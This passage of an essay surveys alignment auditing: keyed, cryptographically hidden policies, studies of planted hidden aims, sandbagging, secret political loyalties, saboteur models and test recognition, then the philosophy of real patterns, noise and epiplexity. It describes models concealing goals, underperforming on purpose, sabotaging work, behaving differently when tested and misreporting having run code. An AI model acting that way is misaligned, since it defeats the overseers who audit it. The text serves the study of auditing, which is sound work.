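Part of the analogy favours the auditor. Suppose the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which for neural networks is similar to the VC dimension d. A deceptive model that misbehaved on much more than one in d inputs would then misbehave often during training, and training would correct it. Any misbehaviour that survives must therefore be rare, and this rarity allows a defender with unlimited time to win the game by relearning the function.

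But relearning works in the game because the trigger is a random input, which the defender's samples will probably miss. A deceptive model would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. If the defender trained a new model from scratch, the conditions that made the first model deceptive could make the new one deceptive too.

The proof that the game is impossible for defenders with limited time uses obfuscated programs with punctured keys. ARC considers it "rather unlikely" that ordinary training would produce something so precise. It thinks training is much more likely to produce networks that are obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still struggle to understand most trained networks. Informal obfuscation is a much weaker obstacle, because better tools might overcome it. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can see through cryptographic obfuscation,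 but nobody has proved anything like this for networks that people merely find hard to read.

Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule out deceptive alignment, because the model would extend its behaviour to new situations without needing training examples that label anything as a trigger. Its trigger could also be a simple rule that is easy to learn, such as "the news in this conversation is more recent than my training data". An auditor could guess that rule and still find it hard to write convincing news from next year.

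Cryptography could make this problem worse even without a secret key. A model could change its behaviour only when its input contains the solution to a puzzle that nobody can solve yet. It could check a solution immediately, but an auditor who knew the whole rule still couldn't produce one to test the model with.

### A model that already knows a cipher

A capable model has been trained on descriptions of standard ciphers, so it wouldn't need to learn one from labelled choices. To break ties with AES, the shopping assistant would only need a key. Kaneko's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the model wouldn't be learning the rule from labels. An auditor with only black-box access would then face the full difficulty of detecting the keyed policy.

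Kaneko points out that if a model runs without outside help, its key must be either in its input, where an auditor with full access can read it, or in its weights. If the model generates the key from random numbers, an auditor who records those numbers can reproduce it. If the model computes the key from its weights, the auditor can rerun the model and get the same key. The key is therefore secret from customers and competitors, but an auditor with the weights and complete records has everything needed to recover it. The auditor still has to recognise that the model is computing a cipher.

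Applying the cipher accurately is another obstacle. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds, and a mistake in any round spoils the result. Anwar and colleagues reported that models get worse at reasoning in codes as the codes become more complex. A model that can run programs could instead run the cipher with a few lines of code, but those lines would appear in the log.

Training would also give the assistant no reason to adopt the keyed policy, because a reward that an efficient program can compute without the key doesn't favour that policy over the honest one. But if the assistant adopted the keyed policy for some other reason, such a reward wouldn't remove it.

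### How audits of planted behaviours have fared

Researchers can't yet count how often training produces hidden aims, so they plant some and see whether auditors find them. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way developers score answers and to conceal this aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model, and according to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of them found it. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that an automated investigator found the same aim in 13% of attempts and failed mainly because it stuck to its early guesses. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

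That game had no harmless models designed to look suspicious, so it couldn't show how often auditors would wrongly flag one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such decoys. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they hid abilities by deliberately underperforming on some tests, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the auditing team had identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

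The team then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. They give no general detection rate because the study had only one auditing team and so few models.

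Auditors do much better when a model makes no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model, and a human then had two hours to review the results. The human put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model. The automated auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured that evidence.

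How a model acquires a behaviour also affects how easily investigators can find it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing a behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. Averaged over all the tools, investigators identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs for document-trained models with the weaker method, and in 22.2% for conversation-trained models with the stronger method. In the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. They warn that behaviours which emerge less directly from training may be harder to find than any of these.

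### A loyalty that only one kind of user sees

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to secretly serve one politician. The models encouraged extreme acts only if the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit that politician. To make the behaviour narrow, they also trained the models to refuse in similar conversations about other politicians or with users who did not hold extreme views.

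In new conversations that met both conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the right views and at most 1% of those about the wrong politician.

The auditors used five black-box techniques, with 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge. They detected nothing when they knew only that models can have hidden aims or secret loyalties, or when they were also told which kind of user activated the behaviour. Once they knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of responses on one model, and most techniques did worse. No technique produced a verified detection on an untrained model. Thirty responses can't establish that a rate is zero, since a technique that works 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of failing 30 times in a row.

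When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations. But one of the untrained models produced similar responses 70% of the time under the same pressure, so the auditor needs controls. Lamerton and Roger ran such a control on one trained model by swapping in the names of four other politicians. The five simpler techniques produced the behaviour in 18% of responses for the right name and 4% to 8% for the others.

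An auditor could try every combination of name and condition. With 100 names, 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, this would take 200,000 conversations, which is many, but far fewer than the 2^128 possible values of a 128-bit key.

The training data revealed more. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones and had another language model rate how worrying 100 random samples were. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were harmful. When about 3% was harmful, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. The rating model missed most of the harmful samples, but finding one would be enough to start an investigation. An attacker could defeat this check by training the behaviour with examples that look innocent individually.

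### Finding a behaviour without its trigger

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily a model learns a bad behaviour, on the idea that a model which already has the behaviour in some rare situation should need less change to show it everywhere. The auditor trains the model briefly on blatant examples while updating only a random fraction of its adjustable weights, then divides the resulting score for the behaviour by the score after updating all of them. The useful range was usually between 3% and 25%, because no model learns anything if the auditor updates too few weights, and every model learns the behaviour if the auditor updates too many.

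The researchers built five models that each misbehaved in one way when told that nobody would review their answers, and five matching controls that never did. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 responses each, couldn't separate the models from their controls. Training 5% of the weights separated all five pairs, although the training examples never mentioned that answers would go unreviewed. The method also distinguished seven of Sheshadri and colleagues' models from the model they were based on, using examples that only resembled the hidden behaviour.

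It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. With 5% of the weights, training brought out 64% of the full effect. It brought out none of the effect for lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found the model doing.

This method requires examples of the behaviour, so an auditor can use it only to confirm or reject an existing suspicion. It doesn't reveal the trigger, and Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it raises false alarms or misses a behaviour.

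### Three reasons why an audit fails

None of these planted behaviours relied on cryptographic hardness, and a well-chosen hint helped the auditors. One correct answer exposed hidden abilities, and a politician's name made a loyalty easier to find. If a behaviour followed a keyed rule, hints about its design would be useless to an auditor without the key.

A simpler explanation for most of the failures is that the tests rarely or never included the situations that trigger them. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that black-box testing is unreliable when the number of tests times the frequency of the relevant situation is about 1 or less. In its model, choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't overcome this limit.

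Real models can be easier to audit, because training often leaves traces outside the trigger. In a study by Sheshadri and colleagues, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

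*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* treats computational hardness as a separate barrier, which stops efficient testers who lack a secret even if they can run many more tests. It also proves that probing a model's internals can overcome both barriers. But the white-box backdoor theorems describe networks in which finding what to probe for is infeasible.

More tests don't help if the system recognises them. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers models whose behaviour depends on some sign that a test is under way. A model that behaves well only when it sees the sign produces the same test results as one that always behaves well, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart. If a model recognises 95% of an auditor's tests, at most 50 out of 1,000 can show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

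A model may behave differently in tests without acting strategically, because it learned habits that fit the test format and don't carry over to ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro notes that, within the test, such habits look the same as strategic behaviour.

Current tests are often easy to recognise. Researchers at Anthropic measured how often a language model acting as judge mistook an audit conversation for the real one. In scenarios that tempted a coding model to cheat, the judge did so 4.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Giving the automated auditor instructions, tools and code from actual deployments raised the rate to 32.8%. In very dramatic scenarios, the test was still recognisable from the task itself.

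An auditor with white-box access can check directly whether a model recognizes tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training a probe on the internal activity behind a model's decisions to predict whether the model is in a test or in real use. If the probe consistently beats chance, the model has the information it would need to behave differently in tests, even if it has never done so.

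## Is "noise" a fact about the behaviour or about the description?

An auditor who calls the shopping assistant's tie-breaking "noise" might mean that the choices follow no pattern, or only that the auditor's description doesn't cover the choices. Under the keyed policy, the choices have a short description that nobody without the key can find. Philosophers disagree about whether such a pattern is real, and the answer affects whether it makes sense to say that a system has a goal nobody could discover.

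### Five bars and some noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asked in what sense beliefs exist, and began with a simpler kind of pattern. He had a program print six frames, each with ten rows of 90 dots. Every row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, which gives each frame five black bars. The program also altered some of the dots at random, and only the noise level differed between frames. In one frame the bars are nearly perfect. Two others have 25% noise. In the last, no bars are visible, and readers have only Dennett's word that the same program produced it.

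Copying a 900-dot frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than such a copy, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For a nearly perfect frame, one such description is "bars, except for dots 57, 88" and so on. Naming one of the 900 dots takes about 10 bits, so listing nine exceptions takes about 90 bits.

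This method fails at higher noise levels. If 225 dots have the wrong colour, naming them all takes about 2,200 bits, more than the 900 needed to copy the frame. A code that uses the 25% error rate needs only about 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 bits in total, plus a few for the bars. If half the dots are wrong, the corrections take the full 900 bits, so knowing about the bars saves nothing.

Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern that is wrong 25% of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, and uses a more complicated pattern that is wrong 5% of the time. If both bet optimally at even odds, Jones doubles his money about every five bets and Brown about every 1.4. But if Jones's pattern is so easy to use that he can place four bets while Brown works out one, Jones gets just as rich. Dennett concludes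 that both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on practical matters such as how dangerous errors are and how much effort the gambler can put in.

The keyed policy is a more one-sided case. A key-holder betting on the ties doubles their money with every bet, while a computationally efficient gambler without the key can do little better than break even, however many bets they place. The auditor can't defend their description as an easier way to make money, and would switch to the key-holder's description if they could.

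### Is a pattern real if almost nobody can see it?

A realist about compression would say that the keyed pattern is in the behaviour. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, explains that how well a program describes some data doesn't depend on the observer. Observers only choose which descriptions suit them, given how much detail, accuracy and computing they want. If the pseudorandom function F and the key take 10,000 bits to write down, they describe a record of a million ties in a hundredth of its length, whether or not the auditor knows it.

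Dennett's last frame may contain a hidden pattern of the same kind. He mentions that his noise was only pseudorandom, so anyone with a description of his computer's generator could reproduce the same series. "Bars, spoiled by this generator with this seed" therefore describes the frame completely. If that description takes fewer than 900 bits, the frame has a pattern by Dennett's criterion, though no viewer can see one.

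Yet Dennett also thinks we should take seriously the "self-contradictory air" of an indiscernible pattern, because a pattern is by definition something an observer might recognise. These two remarks are compatible if the observer can be anyone. Dennett points out that the bars would be very hard to spot if we wrote the dots as base-16 digits, and that creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns we miss. Knowledge also helps observers recognise patterns. Expert chess players remember positions from real games far better than random arrangements of the same pieces, while novices find both equally hard. The key-holder resembles the chess expert, except that a novice can become an expert by studying games, whereas nobody can get the key in a feasible time by studying the ties.

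The realist has more trouble with short records. A 10,000-bit program doesn't shorten a record of 1,000 ties, so by Dennett's criterion there would be no pattern until about 10,000 ties, even though the assistant had followed the same rule from the start. The realist can reply that Dennett treats a frame as a window on an indefinitely larger body of data. The pattern then belongs to all the choices the assistant would make, and a short record includes too few of them for the program to shorten it.

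*Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) discusses James Ladyman and Don Ross's criterion that a real pattern must support predictions from a perspective that something could physically occupy. The key-holder and the assistant both occupy such a perspective. Even if every copy of the key disappeared, a device containing the right 128 bits would still be physically possible, so the pattern would still meet the criterion.

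A stricter version could require that someone actually be able to use the pattern. The pattern would then become real on the day the key leaked, even though the assistant's choices hadn't changed. That sounds odd, but a defender could reply that being a pattern for some observers and not others is a fact about the behaviour, just as being food for cows and not for people is a fact about grass.

Jerry Fodor's standard for real beliefs was stricter than any of these criteria. As Dennett describes his view, beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in someone's behaviour also exists as a structure in the brain. The keyed policy meets even this standard when the assistant's code contains both F and the key.

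### Infinitely many ways to divide the data

McAllister rejects all attempts to separate real patterns from unreal ones. He defines a pattern as any component of the data that leaves a remainder when subtracted, and calls the remainder noise. Oceanographers divide sea-level measurements in several such ways. The largest pattern is the Earth's bulge, which puts the sea about 20 km higher at the equator than at the poles. Uneven gravity puts the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. Tides, winds and currents produce smaller differences, such as 20 cm between the two ends of the Panama Canal. Someone who studies one of these patterns can treat the others as noise.

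Mathematically, we can choose any pattern, because we can count whatever it doesn't match as noise. In a record of 1,000 ties, we could take strict alternation between A and B as the pattern and mark every deviation as noise. Any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records could serve equally well as the pattern, and for measurements such as heights there are infinitely many choices.

McAllister thinks successful prediction cannot pick out the real patterns, because every pattern also occurs in the new data at some noise level. If we call a pattern unreal when its noise level rises, we have set an arbitrary threshold. He also rejects compression as a test, since how well a pattern compresses data depends on everything else that affects the data. The same cause can produce the same pattern in two experiments, but other causes may obscure it in one of them, so that a pattern with no cause behind it happens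 to give the shorter description.

He concludes that all patterns are real, and that "noise" only means the part of the data a researcher isn't currently interested in. In 2005, for example, R. Elizabeth Griffin used old recordings of starlight to study how atmospheric ozone had changed over the twentieth century. Astronomers had ignored the marks ozone left in them because they wanted to know about the stars.

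On this view, each of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys gives a legitimate way to divide the assistant's record into matches and exceptions. The correct key leaves no exceptions in a million ties, while a typical wrong key leaves about half a million. McAllister could accept this and still insist that the keys differ only in their noise levels.

The usual reply is to add the number of bits needed to state the pattern to the number needed to correct its exceptions. Gładziejewski illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each error and ignoring the instruction to repeat. The pattern "01, eight times" takes 2 bits and has ten errors, so the total is 12. "01101111, twice" takes 8 bits and has two errors, so the total is 10. Copying the string takes 16. All three descriptions are possible, but they are not equally good, and most of the other ways to divide the string are worse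 than copying it.

However, "01101110, twice" is a better description than Gładziejewski's winner, because it reproduces the string exactly and takes only 8 bits. We can use the totals to rank only the descriptions that someone has proposed. The missing description is easy to spot for a 16-bit string, but nobody can find the one for the keyed record.

This reply doesn't fully answer McAllister, because a pattern that compresses the data badly may still have a cause. But the auditor needs to infer a cause from very good compression, which is much safer because coin flips can almost never be compressed much. Someone with access to the code could also change one bit of the correct key and see about half of the assistant's later choices change. They couldn't run this test on the wrong keys, because the assistant doesn't store them.

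### How much interpretation does a pattern need?

In 2021, Tyler Millhouse proposed a stricter criterion than Dennett's for whether a pattern is real. He argues that the more complex an interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be. Compression alone ignores how much interpretation the data needs, and with enough interpretation we can find almost anything. The Santa Fe Institute recounts that researchers once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's points of view, to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data.

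An honest assistant's coin flips can be made to match any key if "A" can be read as 1 for some orders and as 0 for others, but the table of readings is then as long as the record. Millhouse's criterion excludes such a complex interpretation. It still counts the keyed policy's pattern as real, because that pattern requires only the interpretation "A means 1 and B means 0". The criterion concerns how complex an interpretation is, not how long it would take to find.

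The verdict is less clear when we interpret a system's internal states. In Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?*, Millhouse explains that an interpretation is simpler when it groups similar physical states and separates dissimilar ones. The internal states of an obfuscated program might look little like the steps of F, so we might need a complicated interpretation to say that the program computes F internally, even though its answers match F exactly.

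Geometry Matters also shows six checkerboard images, each originally 65 KB, that Millhouse compressed to illustrate Dennett's idea. The cleanest shrank to 1 KB and the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58 KB, but the noisiest stayed at 65 KB. These sizes show only what one compressor could do with the images. If a computer made the noise from a short seed, a much smaller description of the noisiest image could exist.

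### Dividing a record for a particular observer

Finzi and colleagues turn this dependence on the observer into a definition. Their observer describes data with a program P that must do two things within a time limit T. It must be able to draw random samples, and it must be able to compute the probability P(x) of any given string x. For a random source X, let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[ log₂(1 / P(X)) ],

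where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over what the source might produce. This is the cost of a two-part description, with a time limit added. Finzi and colleagues then give each part its own name:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[ log₂(1 / P*(X)) ].

S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with time T can extract. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the amount that remains unpredictable to that observer.

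For n coin flips, the best program is a very short one that treats all strings as equally likely, so the epiplexity is a small constant and the entropy is about n bits. A file of randomly generated passwords is similar, in that it is hard to predict but an observer can learn almost nothing from it. A source that strictly alternates between A and B, starting with either one, has little entropy and little epiplexity. Epiplexity is high only when the best program is long, as it is for pictures of animals, whose parts depend on each other in complicated ways.

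The output of a pseudorandom generator belongs with the passwords. Suppose a generator stretches a random seed into n bits, and no efficient test tells the output from coin flips with an advantage above ε. Finzi and colleagues prove that for efficient observers,

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c and S ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. With a good generator, nε is negligible, so nearly the whole string counts as entropy and almost none of it as structure.

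This follows from how little an efficient program P saves on average compared with plain copying, which uses n bits. As with short programs in general, P saves at least t bits on a string of coin flips with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. An efficient test can check whether P saves that much, so for the generator's output the probability is at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε. Adding up these probabilities over all possible savings gives an average saving of at most about 1.4 + nε bits. That is too little to make up for the length of a long program, so the best program for the generator's output is hardly longer than the best one for coin flips.

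The generator can draw samples quickly by picking a seed and running, but the observer can't use it as the program, because the program must also compute the probability of a given string. That requires knowing how many seeds produce the string, and no efficient method can count them. Writing one particular seed into the program doesn't help either, because it is almost always the wrong one.

The same holds for the keyed policy with a randomly drawn key. Suppose that the program for F takes 9,872 bits, so that the program and the key together take 10,000. A record of a million ties then divides up very differently for three observers:

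| Observer | Structure | Unpredictable part |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor with limited time | a small constant | about 1,000,000 bits |
| Auditor with unlimited time | about 9,900 bits | 128 bits (the key) |
| Key-holder | about 9,900 bits | none |

An auditor could estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the ties. Finzi and colleagues suggest scoring the network on each new example before training on it, plotting the errors, and measuring the area between the curve and its final level. On the keyed ties, the errors would start at about one bit per tie and stay there, so the area would be close to zero, as it would be for real coin flips.

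A realist might object that epiplexity measures the observer's access to the structure and not the structure itself. Finzi and colleagues would accept that description. They want to know what a learner can get out of data, and they think measures that assume unlimited computing power are misleading for that purpose, because under such measures an encrypted file counts as readable to people who have no way to read it.

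### Two kinds of relativity

The line between pattern and noise depends on the choice of programming language and computing budget, but these two choices matter to very different degrees.

Changing the language shifts the length of the shortest description by at most the length of an interpreter. If the interpreter takes 50,000 bits, the 10,000-bit description of the keyed policy grows to at most 60,000 bits, still far less than a million. The shift is at most 0.05 bits per tie, and this bound shrinks as the record gets longer.

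For long records, then, choosing a language is like choosing a temperature scale. Dennett recounts Donald Davidson's remark that air can be both 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius without contradiction, and that this doesn't make temperature less real. Changing the language also doesn't help the auditor find the key. An interpreter slows programs by only a polynomial factor, so whatever was infeasible in one language remains infeasible in the other. Someone could design a language with the right key built in, but if they guessed the key, their chance of being right would be 2⁻¹²⁸.

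The observer's computing power makes a difference that doesn't shrink as the record grows. A limited auditor needs about one bit to describe each tie, while an unlimited auditor needs almost none. With enough computing power, an auditor can reduce a million bits of apparent noise to a known program and a 128-bit key. An auditor who already has the key can do the same without searching for it. Without the key, a limited auditor has no feasible way to convert the long description into the short one.

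Once we fix a computing budget, the amount of structure an observer can extract has a definite value, so noise is not a matter of opinion. The record doesn't determine which budget to fix, but the auditor already has one. They can say that the choices are "noise to anyone with this much computing and no key", which is a claim about both the behaviour and the observer. Nearly all long records of real coin flips are noise to any observer, because no shorter description of them exists. The auditor can't tell from the record whether it is noise to everyone or has structure that a key or more computing would reveal.

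### Can a system have a goal that nobody can find?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* takes relativity further. It argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a system fits the framework someone uses to model it. One reason is that any goal can be made more specific. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. A mouse may want cheese, or this particular piece of cheese, or only to stop being hungry. The paper argues that we probably can't, in general, distinguish a goal from a slightly more detailed one without impractically precise definitions.

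"Serve the customer" and "serve the customer and match the key" are a pair of this kind, but the ties can separate them. The second goal predicts every tie correctly and the first predicts none, which anyone with the key can check. Other pairs can't be separated yet. For example, "match the key" and "match the key until 2030" fit every record from before 2030 equally well.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* also doubts that we can find goals by looking inside a system. In its experiment, up to 1,000 simple networks were each trained on one of two tasks. Classifiers that saw only the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. The paper takes this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

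But the failure of these classifiers is weak evidence, because the white-box backdoor theorems describe patterns in weights that no efficient classifier detects but anyone with the secret can confirm. The paper also warns that a failure to measure something doesn't show that it is absent. It accepts measures of goal-directedness as useful tools if their users state their assumptions, and such a measure is enough for the keyed policy. The assistant's full score for "match the key" is relative to that named goal, but everyone who calculates it with that goal gets the same number.

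Dennett describes a deeper problem. He imagines two people who agree on everything a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks there is no fact about which program it is really running. The same could happen if the shopping assistant matched the key in only 95% of ties. One key-holder might say that it tries to match the key and sometimes fails, while another might say that it deliberately departs from the key on certain orders. If neither account were shorter or predicted better, we couldn't choose between them from its behaviour.

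When the assistant matches the key every time, there is a pattern to find. This is more like a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. The number has those factors even if nobody can find them, and anyone given the factors can check them by multiplying. Likewise, even if nobody can find the key, anyone given it can check it against the record.

On Dennett's view, we should call the hidden pattern a goal if doing so makes the behaviour much easier to predict. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. A vast arrangement of cells could, in principle, play chess against itself. We could calculate its next move by following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or we could assume that it wants to win and look for a good move.

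Calling the keyed policy a goal offers no comparable advantage. It makes the policy's choices no easier to predict than calling it a rule does, because all the predictive power comes from the key.

Dennett compares someone watching the Game of Life with a cryptographer facing a new cipher text, who might find the right perspective through luck or cleverness. A single guess at a modern cipher's 128-bit key succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and known attacks do little better. We can still meaningfully say that a system has a goal nobody can find, as long as stating the goal would describe the system's behaviour more briefly than listing its choices. If no such statement exists for any observer, attributing a hidden goal adds nothing to the list.
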